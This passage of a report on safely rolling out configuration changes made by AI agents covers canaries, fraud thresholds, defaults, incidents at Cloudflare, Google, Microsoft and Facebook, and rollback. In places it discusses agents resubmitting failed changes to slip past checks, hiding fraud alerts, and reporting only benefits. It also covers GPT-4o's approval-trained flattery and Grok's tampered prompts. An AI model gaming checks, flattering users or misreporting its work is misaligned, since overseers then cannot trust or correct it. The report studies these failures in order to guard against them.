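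Under this load, programs on the servers waited for one another to release shared resources, and requests piled up until the servers stopped responding. The network then sent their traffic to healthy servers, which failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were unresponsive. The waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again when engineers restarted them.

A longer rollout would probably not have helped, because the problem had not appeared in more than three months of worldwide use. A canary tests a change only under the conditions that occur while engineers are watching. To learn how a change behaves under heavier load, they have to create that load. For example, they could send extra traffic to a few servers running the new version until each carries as much as it would at the busiest hour if a fifth of the other servers were out of service. The test servers should include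 the newest hardware. Engineers also have to be ready to remove the extra traffic quickly, since the test may break those servers for real users.

The update changed software, but the shop's timeout could fail in the same way. A shop that expects its bank to slow down on Saturdays should simulate a slow bank during the rollout, or keep the change at a small stage through a Saturday. Neither precaution helps with a condition nobody has thought of.

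### Many rollouts at once

If agents start 500 rollouts a day and the monitoring raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless changes, the company will reverse about 25 harmless changes a day. If 0.5% of the changes are harmful, that is only two or three a day. Even if the canaries caught every harmful change, needless reversals would outnumber useful ones by about ten to one.

An agent can also get a harmful change past a canary by resubmitting it after it fails. If the canary catches the change 80% of the time, the change has a 20% chance of getting through on one attempt and a 49% chance over three. An agent should therefore have to find out why a change failed before it can try again, and a person should decide whether a repeated failure is a false alarm.

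A stricter test reduces false alarms for a reasonable increase in waiting time. To have one needless reversal a day instead of 25, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Detecting a rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.2% would then take about 46,300 requests in each group instead of 23,500, which would roughly double the wait. The 0.2% rate has to apply to the whole rollout, because checking ten unrelated measurements at 0.2% each would produce almost ten false alarms a day.

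Rollouts also overlap. If agents work around the clock and each rollout takes an hour, about 21 are in progress at any time. They should not all share the same canary machines, because a failure there could come from any of the 21 changes, and the system might have to reverse them all. Giving each change a separate, randomly chosen canary solves most of this. The other 20 changes then affect each change's canary and comparison group about equally, so they rarely distort the result.

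Random canaries do not protect against changes that are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the online shop's database has room for 40 more connections, and two agents each make a change that needs 25. Either change would be safe alone, but together they exceed the limit. If each change is first released to a random 1% of machines, only about 0.01% of machines run both, so the combination gets almost no testing until both changes have spread. With 21 rollouts in progress, there are 210 possible pairs of changes.

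Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure of this kind on 30 September 2026. Microsoft updates the gateways in its cloud network gradually, but a temporary restriction had paused the updates for a group of them. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their configuration from a shared service. An earlier change had slowed that service, and it could not keep up with the requests.

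The gradual process also had a fault in its health check. Some gateways work in pairs, so one can carry traffic while the other restarts. The check marked a restarted gateway as healthy before the gateway had recovered its configuration, and the process then restarted the other one. Some customers lost their connections because neither gateway was ready. The failures affected at least 33 regions over almost six hours. Microsoft is changing the process so that paused updates resume in stages too.

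Overlapping changes also make failures harder to trace. The day before, a Microsoft AI service in Sweden had failed for about six hours after a planned deployment of another service cleared its stored data and sent 20 times the usual traffic to a shared system. Engineers reviewed the failing service's recent deployments about an hour and 20 minutes into the outage. They did not link the extra traffic to the other service's deployment until half an hour after everything was working again.

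Meta uses machine learning to reduce unnecessary alerts and to speed up "bisecting", a way of finding which recent change caused a failure. Engineers reverse half of the recent changes, see whether the failure stops, and then search the half that contains the cause in the same way. If a single change is to blame, they can find it among 21 changes in at most five rounds, or 25 minutes at five minutes a round.

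Making changes one at a time avoids the confusion but limits how many can be released. Front Door holds a customer's next change until the previous one has finished, so two changes in a row can take 40 minutes. A single queue with a 20-minute rollout could handle 72 changes a day, far fewer than 500. A company could instead give each service its own queue and let unrelated services change at the same time. Services that share a database should share a queue, or at least a limit on the total connections their changes may add.

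### Urgent security changes

Delaying a fix is risky when attackers are already exploiting the weakness. However, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from former security officials and others that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

A company can use similar arithmetic to compare the harm from delaying a rule with the harm from releasing a bad one. Suppose attackers break into two of its customers' websites every hour until a new rule protects them. If the rule spreads steadily over four hours, half the sites are unprotected on average, so the delay leads to about four break-ins. Suppose also that one such rule in 100 makes 30% of requests fail. In the earlier example, a bad change released everywhere caused 39.3 million failures, and one stopped at 1% of traffic caused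 69,000. At that rate, releasing a rule everywhere at once causes an average of 393,000 failed requests, compared with 690 for a staged release.

Many companies would accept the failed requests to prevent four break-ins, because users can easily reload a page but nobody can recover stolen data. Shortening the stages would be better than either option. If the rule goes to 1% of traffic for five minutes and then everywhere, the delay allows about 0.17 break-ins on average. In those five minutes the canary handles 50,000 requests, which is enough to detect a doubling of the error rate. A failure rate of 30% would be obvious in the first second.

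A five-minute canary would probably have caught the faults behind both Cloudflare outages and the Firebase crashes, which caused damage almost as soon as the changes arrived. It will miss slight faults and slow ones, such as the crash in Front Door's background clean-up, so engineers have to keep watching after an urgent release, with the old configuration ready to restore.

Much security work can wait longer. Front Door's lists of suspicious internet addresses and known attacks get new entries every day, and Microsoft releases these updates in several stages with waits of more than 12 hours. All customers share the lists, so a bad entry could harm everyone. A customer's own rule against an attack in progress needs to be released faster.

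A person should decide which changes are urgent enough for shorter waits, because the waits are a safeguard and an agent may be misled by the word "urgent" in an outdated ticket or a message from an attacker. The decision should cover only the urgent change itself. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage came from turning off a testing tool, which could have waited, rather than from the urgent protection.

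## Defaults, thresholds and prompts whose harm appears late

A rollout judged by error rates stops a change only if it raises those rates. A bank that catches less fraud or a chatbot that gives worse advice may produce no errors, so the change passes every stage. The harm appears weeks later in customers' complaints, when few people will connect it with the change. As paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours won't reveal the harm if complaints take three weeks to arrive.

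### A fraud cut-off

Suppose a bank handles 1 million card payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A program gives each payment a risk score, and staff investigate every payment that scores above a cut-off. The investigators have fallen behind, so an agent raises the cut-off.

| Per million payments | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts** | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| **Frauds caught** | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |
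| **Frauds missed** | 100 | 300 |
| **False alarms** | 4,100 | 800 |
| **Share of alerts that are frauds** | 18% | 47% |

Missed frauds have tripled, but they don't appear on the alert dashboard because the program treats each one as an ordinary payment. The dashboard now looks much better because the queue is 70% shorter and nearly half the alerts are real frauds.

A canary would be little help. If it received 1% of the month's payments, those would include about ten frauds. The old cut-off would miss one of them and the new one three, and nobody would know about the missed frauds until the cardholders read their statements.

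The new cut-off could still be the right choice. For each extra fraud it misses, investigators have 17.5 fewer alerts to check, nearly all of them for honest payments. A bank might accept this if most frauds are small, but to decide, it needs the agent to report the extra missed frauds as well as the shorter queue.

### Two firms that investigated too few alerts

American financial firms must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they use similar scores to find them. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, investigated only groups of alerts with a risk score of 20 or more. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), the firm's own analyses had shown by April 2020 that some groups below 20 would have led to reports. Merrill and Bank of America kept the cut-off at 20 until December 2023. Merrill settled the SEC's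 charges without admitting or denying them.

U.S. Bank had better evidence of what its alert limits missed. For about five years, until 2014, it capped the number of alerts to suit the number of investigators it employed. It also ran "below-threshold testing", in which investigators examined a sample of transactions just below the alert thresholds. In one year, about half of the sampled transactions led to a report, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

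The bank later re-examined six months of its activity, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. About 9% of the new alerts therefore led to a report. The share was probably higher in the samples because they came from just below the limits, where suspicious activity is likely to be more common.

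Neither account blames an AI agent, but an agent told to clear a backlog could hide alerts in the same way. Other automation can too. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes a regulator's order against a bank whose automated system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review.

Below-threshold testing takes little work. In the fraud example, the new cut-off removes 3,500 alerts that contain 200 frauds. If investigators checked 350 of these payments at random, they would find about 20 frauds, which is enough for a rough estimate of the total. The test would not help with the 100 frauds that the old cut-off also missed, because they are scattered among 995,000 other payments.

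### Raising an alarm threshold

Suppose 0.5% of a shop's payments normally fail, and an agent raises the alarm threshold from 1% to 5% after a few false alarms. Nothing goes wrong that week. Two months later, an unrelated change makes 3% of payments fail, which would have alerted an engineer under the old threshold but no longer does. If customers attempt 20,000 payments a day, an extra 500 fail every day until somebody investigates the complaints.

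If the shop's staged rollouts use the same threshold to decide when to stop, they will also let the unrelated change through. A test on the day the agent raises the threshold cannot measure this harm, because the fault the threshold will hide does not exist yet.

U.S. Bank had a rule with a similar effect. If an account had set off an alert in the previous 90 days, the system would not raise another, however suspicious the new activity looked. FinCEN reports that a review of just three of the bank's monitoring rules found about 6,888 useful alerts suppressed for this reason.

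The shop can keep the old alarm running without letting it wake anyone. Whenever failures pass 1%, the system adds a line to a log, which an engineer reads once a week. A fault that makes 3% of payments fail might then last a few days instead of months.

### Changing a default

Many systems store a setting only for users who have chosen one. For everyone else, the program looks up the default each time it needs a value, so a new default applies to them immediately.

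Suppose a bank texts its customers about every card payment above £50 unless they choose a different amount, and 900,000 of its 1 million customers have never changed it. An agent raises the default to £200 to save money on messages. Those customers stop hearing about payments between £50 and £200, so they may not notice a thief who spends £150 at a time until their next statement.

Some of those customers had looked at the setting, decided that £50 suited them and left it alone. The bank cannot tell from its records which customers did this and which never looked. To avoid changing the setting for either group, the bank can save £50 as the value for every existing customer and apply the new default only to people who join later. However, it should not then judge the new default by comparing new customers with existing ones, who may differ in many other ways.

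### Claude Code, March and April 2026

AI products have this problem too. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes. Two were configuration changes, one to a default and the other to a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a product sends to its AI model with the user's request).

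| Change | Configuration? | Live in 2026 | What Anthropic found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Yes | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Program meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but cleared it on every later turn | No, a bug in the code | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing: the change passed reviews and tests |
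| Prompt line limiting the length of the model's messages | Yes | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of testing |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. When people complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. This could mean that most were satisfied, or only that few people change a default even after a reminder. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

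The prompt line was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that this line had lowered quality by 3%.

A small loss like this is easy to miss even with the right evaluation. If the model solved 67% of tasks instead of 70%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,800 attempts with each prompt to detect the loss reliably, by the same formula as for a canary. Running the same tasks with both prompts would reduce the number needed.

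The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

According to InfoQ (2026), an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, measured Claude Code's behaviour more directly by analysing 6,852 of its session files. She found that the tool had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit, but a company could track the same behaviour daily and might notice a decline before there were enough complaints to stand out.

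Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it has also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which engineers wait and watch before going further.

### ChatGPT, April 2025

OpenAI's case was mainly a change to the model, not to configuration. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a newly trained version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update changed the default personality for all of them.

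OpenAI had compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users. The test measured approval ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

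Flattery can raise all three measures, so a longer test with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident. The company had also begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured flattery.

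By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Its remedy began that night with a configuration change, an edit to the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

### Grok, 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, but did not say who made it or how.

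Users noticed the edit within a day because Grok's replies were so strange. It might have lasted much longer if it had only made Grok slightly more favourable to one side on political questions. Somebody at xAI had made an edit of that kind earlier, in February, telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction after users found it in the prompt, which they could read.

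After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Review would not necessarily have stopped the next failure. In July, a code update reactivated old instructions that xAI had stopped using but never deleted, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The trigger was a code change, but the harmful instructions were unused configuration, much like the Power Peg code that Knight Capital had left on its servers.

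xAI tested the instructions separately and blamed three passages, in an account quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that sentence in the history of the prompts xAI had published. He recommended that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, since outsiders can check only the text they see.

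### A procedure for slow harm

A company cannot watch all of an agent's changes for weeks. It can reserve that effort for changes to safeguards, to defaults that reach many people and to prompts. For each of these, the agent should submit a short record along with its proposal. Here is one for the fraud cut-off:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Expected effect** | Alerts fall from 5,000 to 1,500 per million payments; missed frauds rise from 100 to no more than 120 |
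| **Measure of harm** | Frauds that customers report after the program let the payment through |
| **Comparison** | A random 10% of customers get the new cut-off for eight weeks; the rest keep the old one |
| **Expiry** | The old cut-off returns after 12 weeks unless the owner renews the change |
| **Owner** | A named manager responsible for fraud losses |

Before the change, the agent has to state the harm it expects as well as the benefit, because it could present almost any result as a success if it wrote the prediction afterwards. For a threshold, it can often test the prediction before the change reaches anyone, by applying the new cut-off to last year's payments and counting the known frauds that would have got through. In this example, the count would be about 300 per million payments, and the bank could reject the proposal that day. Past data are less useful for a prompt, because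 users would have responded differently to different answers.

A measure of harm should not improve just because the change hides the problem. The number of alerts, for example, falls when the alert threshold rises, even if the harm continues. Banks can count fraud reports because victims usually complain, but nobody complains about successful money laundering, so firms have to look for it with a method such as U.S. Bank's sampling of transactions below the alert threshold. For a chatbot, testers could describe an obviously bad plan and count how often the model praises it.

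To detect a rise in missed frauds from 100 to 300 per million payments, the bank needs about 78,500 payments in each group it compares. A tenth of its customers make that many in just over three weeks. Customers then need time to read their statements and report the frauds, so eight weeks is reasonable for the whole trial.

If the bank first applies the new cut-off to a tenth of its customers, it would miss about 37 extra frauds in eight weeks, compared with about 330 if it switched nine tenths. When a change is too urgent to begin with so few people, the bank can still keep the old value for a tenth of customers and compare the two groups.

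Agents may also make many changes whose individual effects are too small to measure. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes that each add five missed frauds per million payments. Even if the bank split all its customers evenly, it would need more than ten years to detect the effect of one change. Together, the 20 changes would double missed frauds from 100 to 200 per million. The bank could detect that increase with a group of 10% of customers in about ten weeks, plus the time customers take to report the frauds. It should therefore keep one group of customers on the old settings throughout, apart from urgent security fixes. This group could also help the bank detect changes that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI thought its model might have become flattering because of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

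A bad value with no expiry date can stay in place for years because nobody has a reason to look at it again. According to the SEC, a group of firms that included Merrill Lynch applied a $25,000 threshold for reporting certain suspicious transactions when the rules required $5,000. The mistake lasted more than ten years and led to nearly 1,500 missing reports, according to FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator.

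Restoring an old value is itself a configuration change, and the old value may no longer be safe. If the bank has since moved half its investigators to other work, 5,000 alerts a month would overwhelm the rest. The system should warn the owner two weeks ahead and restore the value in stages. If a sudden return could cause an outage, the expiry date should trigger a review instead of an automatic reversal.

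An agent may finish its task in minutes, while the results take two months to arrive. Somebody has to own the change, read the results, and have the authority to restore the old value.

Naming an owner is not enough if that person benefits from ignoring the harm. U.S. Bank's caps on alerts let it employ fewer investigators, and the managers responsible kept the caps despite repeated warnings. FinCEN later penalised one official, whose subordinates and regulators had told him the caps were dangerous. The bank in the example should choose an owner who is not judged on keeping the queue short, and send the results to at least one other person.

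U.S. Bank also ended the tests that were revealing the problem. Neither the agent nor the owner should be able to change the measure or end the comparison early without someone else's approval, except to restore the old value because the change is doing harm.

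## Stopping and undoing a bad change

When a bad change gets through, the engineer on call has to notice the failure, find the change that triggered it, stop it from spreading, restore a working configuration and confirm that the service has recovered. These steps can overlap. An engineer who doesn't yet know which change triggered the failure can pause every rollout in progress to keep the failure from growing during the search. Finding the change often takes the longest, as it did in the Firebase outage.

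### One record of every change

Suppose the shop starts charging customers twice, though nobody has changed the code. An engineer who looks only in the repository won't find the cause. The flag service logs flag changes, the cloud provider logs console edits, and the agents keep transcripts of their work.

If all these changes are in one searchable record, the engineer can look up changes to anything the checkout program reads. At 400 changes a day, the shop has made 1,600 since Tuesday morning. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 53 hours, but if only 12 affect the checkout, reviewing those takes 24 minutes. Searching only for changes made shortly before the failure would miss the timeout, which changed on Tuesday but did no harm until Saturday.

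| Field | Entry for the timeout | Use in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Tuesday, 10:02; on all servers by 10:03 | Shows whether the change came before the failure |
| **Author** | Settings agent 4, working for a named engineer | Shows whom to ask and whose access to suspend |
| **Task** | "Stop the checkout page freezing" | Leads to other changes made for the same task |
| **Old value** | 30 seconds | Gives the value to restore |
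| **New value** | 3 seconds | Shows what the program is using now |
| **Reach** | Checkout program, 1,000 servers, all customers | Shows which failures the change could explain |

The settings system should log each change as it applies it, because an agent's own summary may leave out a step. The log also has to stay readable when the service is down. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) proposes using the trail of an agent's actions as a starting point for rollback, but that requires a record of the previous values. If an agent changes a timeout from 30 to 3, an entry with only "set timeout to 3" isn't enough to restore the old setting.

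The record of changes should include those that few people would call configuration, such as the change to database permissions that led to Cloudflare's outage in November 2025. Cloudflare has since required a company-wide log of changes, though it gives no figures on how much faster its investigations have become.

Changes are so frequent that almost any failure will come shortly after one. A logged change is therefore only a possible cause until its timing and the systems it affected match the failure, or until reversing it helps.

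### Restoring the last known good

Before restoring a value, the engineer has to stop whatever might put the bad one back. Cloudflare's bot-detection program was producing a new file every five minutes, so it would soon have replaced a good file. An agent still working on the frozen checkout page could find the timeout back at 30 and cut it to 3 again, so the engineer should cancel the agent's task before reversing its edit.

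A rollback usually restores the last known good configuration, but it is hard to decide when a configuration should count as good. Azure Front Door applied the label too early, and no practical waiting period catches every fault. If the shop labels a configuration good after 24 hours without trouble, Thursday's configuration qualifies by Saturday, even though it contains the 3-second timeout.

Restoring Monday's configuration would fix the timeout but also reverse the other 1,599 changes, perhaps including a security fix. When the engineer knows which change caused the failure, reversing only that change is usually safer. Restoring everything makes sense when the cause is unknown and the failure is severe enough to justify losing the other changes. The shop needs to keep several old configurations so that it can do this.

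An old configuration may also no longer work with the programs that read it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that update themselves, recommends testing the rollback procedure. Its recovery package includes the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools and interfaces, the feature flags and any steps needed to convert stored data back. A company could prepare the same package for ordinary services and test the rollback before it needs one.

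### When a program cannot read its new configuration

A program that receives a damaged or incomplete file can keep its old configuration, continue with less protection, or refuse service. Engineers need to choose one in advance, because the program must act before anyone can look at the file.

| Fallback | Suitable case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old configuration** | A list of traits for detecting bots, where an hour-old copy works nearly as well | The program may run on old values for months if no alarm reports it |
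| **Continue with less protection** | A check on how much each customer may use, when no old copy is available | Some customers exceed their limits |
| **Refuse service** | A trading program that cannot read its spending limit | Legitimate orders wait until someone repairs the file |

Engineers call the last two "failing open" and "failing closed". Cloudflare now keeps the old configuration where it can. For each case where it can't, its teams have decided whether a reduced service is better than none. For bot detection, they chose to let traffic through.

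Keeping the old configuration is wrong when the new one takes something away. If a company removes a dismissed employee's access but the new permissions list is unreadable, the old list still lets that person in.

Letting traffic through also requires a sensible substitute value. Cloudflare's older proxy used a poor one in November 2025, when it gave every visitor a score of zero. Cloudflare later concluded that the software should have let visitors through with a passable score.

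None of these fallbacks would help with the checkout timeout, because the program can read the number 3 perfectly well.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud checks each request from a customer's program before carrying it out. A program called Service Control does some of these checks, including checks on quotas, the limits on how much a customer may use. Google's incident report gives the fullest account of Service Control's failure, and Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces that report. The failure disrupted services including Ventrata's own checkout and payments.

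On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. A blank field in a policy would cause the code to crash Service Control. Google released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google (2025) describes the change on its status page as an automated quota update. The system copied it worldwide within seconds because quotas apply globally. Service Control read the blank fields in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

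| Time from the start | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing to switch off the new checks |
| About 25 minutes | The off switch was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch was in place, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1 had recovered |
| 3 hours | Google declared the incident over |

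Engineers found the cause quickly, and they had built an off switch, called a "red button", along with the new code. Even so, preparing the switch and sending it out took half an hour of the first 40 minutes. A company with a similar switch should measure how long it takes to work everywhere, not just check that it exists.

Recovery then caused an overload in us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, because the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start and to redirect some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes according to the incident report, slightly less than the time given on the status page.

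Google's Service Control lacked a standard protection called randomised exponential backoff, in which a program that gets no answer waits a random time before trying again and doubles the maximum wait after each failure. Suppose 1,000 servers restart together and their database can answer 100 requests a second. If they all retry every second, the database receives ten times what it can handle. With backoff starting at a maximum wait of 1 second, the fifth round of retries is spread over 16 seconds, so the database would receive only about 63 requests a second even if all 1,000 servers were still retrying.

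The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud.

Google froze changes to Service Control until it could repair the system. It promised to let requests through when a quota check fails, copy global data in stages, add random waits, and put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

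According to the report, a flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging, before it reached customers. But this would have worked only if someone had tested a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for a few internal projects. Copying the policy to one region at a time would have been more reliable protection, because the first region to receive it would have crashed while the others kept working.

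### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's six-hour outage also disabled the tools needed to fix it. According to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), a command run during routine maintenance disconnected all of the company's data centres. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the data centres. Facebook had a tool that should have blocked such commands, but a bug prevented it from blocking this one.

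A sensible fallback then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that direct users to its services. Each site withdraws from the internet if it loses contact with the data centres, because that normally means its own connection is faulty and users are better off with another site. This time every site lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working. Anyone choosing a fallback for one machine should consider what happens if every machine uses it at once.

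Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely. Their separate emergency network was also down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Rogers's engineers faced much the same problem nine months later. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but strict security slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even in person.

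Once the backbone was working, turning everything on at once could have caused new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches (stores of frequently used data), so engineers increased the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the backbone.

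### Emergency access

Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth slower recovery from a rare failure. Cloudflare had less reason to accept slower recovery, because its own security controls had delayed two repairs in three weeks.

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people trying to repair it. Its "break glass" procedure for emergencies gave only a handful of employees extra access, and only to some of the tools. Cloudflare therefore reviewed which tools engineers need in order to observe, investigate and change the live system. It built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts.

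After small teams had practised, Cloudflare held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 people. It has also set up a team to keep customers informed during major outages, which has held its own drills. Cloudflare's account does not say how long people took to get access, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the new routes would save.

Emergency access gives attackers another way in. A company can reduce that risk by raising an alarm whenever someone uses the access and making it expire after a few hours. The company should not give this access to an agent, which may have triggered the outage or may itself depend on the broken network. If agents normally handle rollbacks, engineers also need to practice doing them by hand regularly.

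### What rollback cannot repair

Restoring the timeout to 30 seconds stops new double payments but does not return anyone's money. Other changes leave similar damage:

| Damage | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Customers charged twice | Refund them |
| Messages sent to the wrong people | Send a correction |
| Customer records deleted | Restore a backup, without anything added since |
| Private data published | Warn the people affected and replace any exposed passwords |
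| Unwanted shares bought | Sell them at whatever price the market offers |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A flag flip is usually reversible. A double charge is compensatable, since a refund makes up for it without erasing it. Publishing private data is irreversible.

Few systems for agents include a way to undo a bad change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found some kind of rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Some of those mechanisms only correct the agent's stored information. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, were even rarer.

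Agents can also repeat the damage while trying to repair it. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, as when the shop's checkout charges people twice. In the main study, two small open models attempted 12 workplace tasks in 2,880 pairs of runs, each made up of a normal run and one with a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

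A common rule, resending any failed request up to three times, duplicated the action in 53.3% of runs, including every run on the five tasks where nothing guarded against repeats. On the three tasks where the receiving system supported it, labelling each request with a unique key let the system recognise repeats. The duplicates disappeared, and every agent that could do the task recovered.

Larger commercial models were also less reliable during recovery than under normal conditions. But a stronger model is not the main remedy, because an agent cannot know whether a payment went through unless it can check. If the shop asks an agent to refund customers who paid twice, the refund system should reject a second refund for the same charge.

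The best time to deal with irreversible effects is before the change. A company can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, or hide records for 30 days before deleting them. During either delay, rollback can still repair a mistake that would otherwise be irreversible.

### Agents that undo their own repairs

A staged rollout can reverse a change automatically because the system tracks which machines have the new value. In a wider outage, an agent has to work out which of many changes to reverse, and it may choose the wrong one.

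In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a system of agents that repairs cloud services and undoes its own failed attempts. Before each attempt, it records the state of the parts it will change. It then runs at most 20 commands and scores the service's condition by its alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, it undoes the commands in reverse order. The system refuses actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

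The researchers tested the system on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 1 minute 13 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 13 minutes 32 seconds |

Undo helped a great deal because failed repairs often left the service harder to fix, but the test covered only 13 failures. In another benchmark, the system repaired 9 of 18 failures. However, in 8 of the 18, the simulated fault disappeared when the affected programs restarted, whereas a real configuration error would have returned.

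Chen and colleagues guarantee that the service is never in worse condition after a repair attempt than before repairs began, but it can get worse during the attempt. In one of their examples, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and customers would notice the increase. The guarantee also assumes that undo works perfectly and that no other agent is changing the system. The second assumption would rarely be true at a company with 21 rollouts in progress.

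Newer results make the benefit of undo less clear. *SREGym* tested the same system in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5% of failures, the best result in the benchmark, which the researchers credit to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, with the same model but no such mechanism, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, the undo system's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. A stronger model may need undo less often, although a company would still want it for failed repairs.

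Agents in that benchmark also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, in some cases by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar fix. Such repairs are useful during an outage, but engineers still have to find the cause afterwards.

Evidence from live services is scarce. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run services. Only two, including Chen and colleagues' system, could make changes on their own, and neither had been tested in a controlled trial in production. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, the company's reliability engineers have built agents that in some cases fix problems autonomously. According to another account, Google keeps a person in the loop for now, because a command that is safe in one situation may be harmful in another.

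### When an agent should roll back alone

The argument for letting agents act is speed. In the service with 1 million requests a minute, a change that makes 30% of them fail causes 300,000 failures a minute. If an agent reversed the change in 2 minutes and a person would have needed 20, the agent would prevent 5.4 million failures. If it reversed the wrong change and delayed the real repair by five minutes, it would add 1.5 million. On these assumptions, an agent that was right four times out of five would prevent a net average of about 4 million failures per outage, and one that was right only a quarter of the time would still prevent about 225,000.

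That calculation assumes that a wrong reversal only wastes time. But if the agent removes a security fix by reverting a change, attackers may steal data, and restoring the fix later won't undo the theft.

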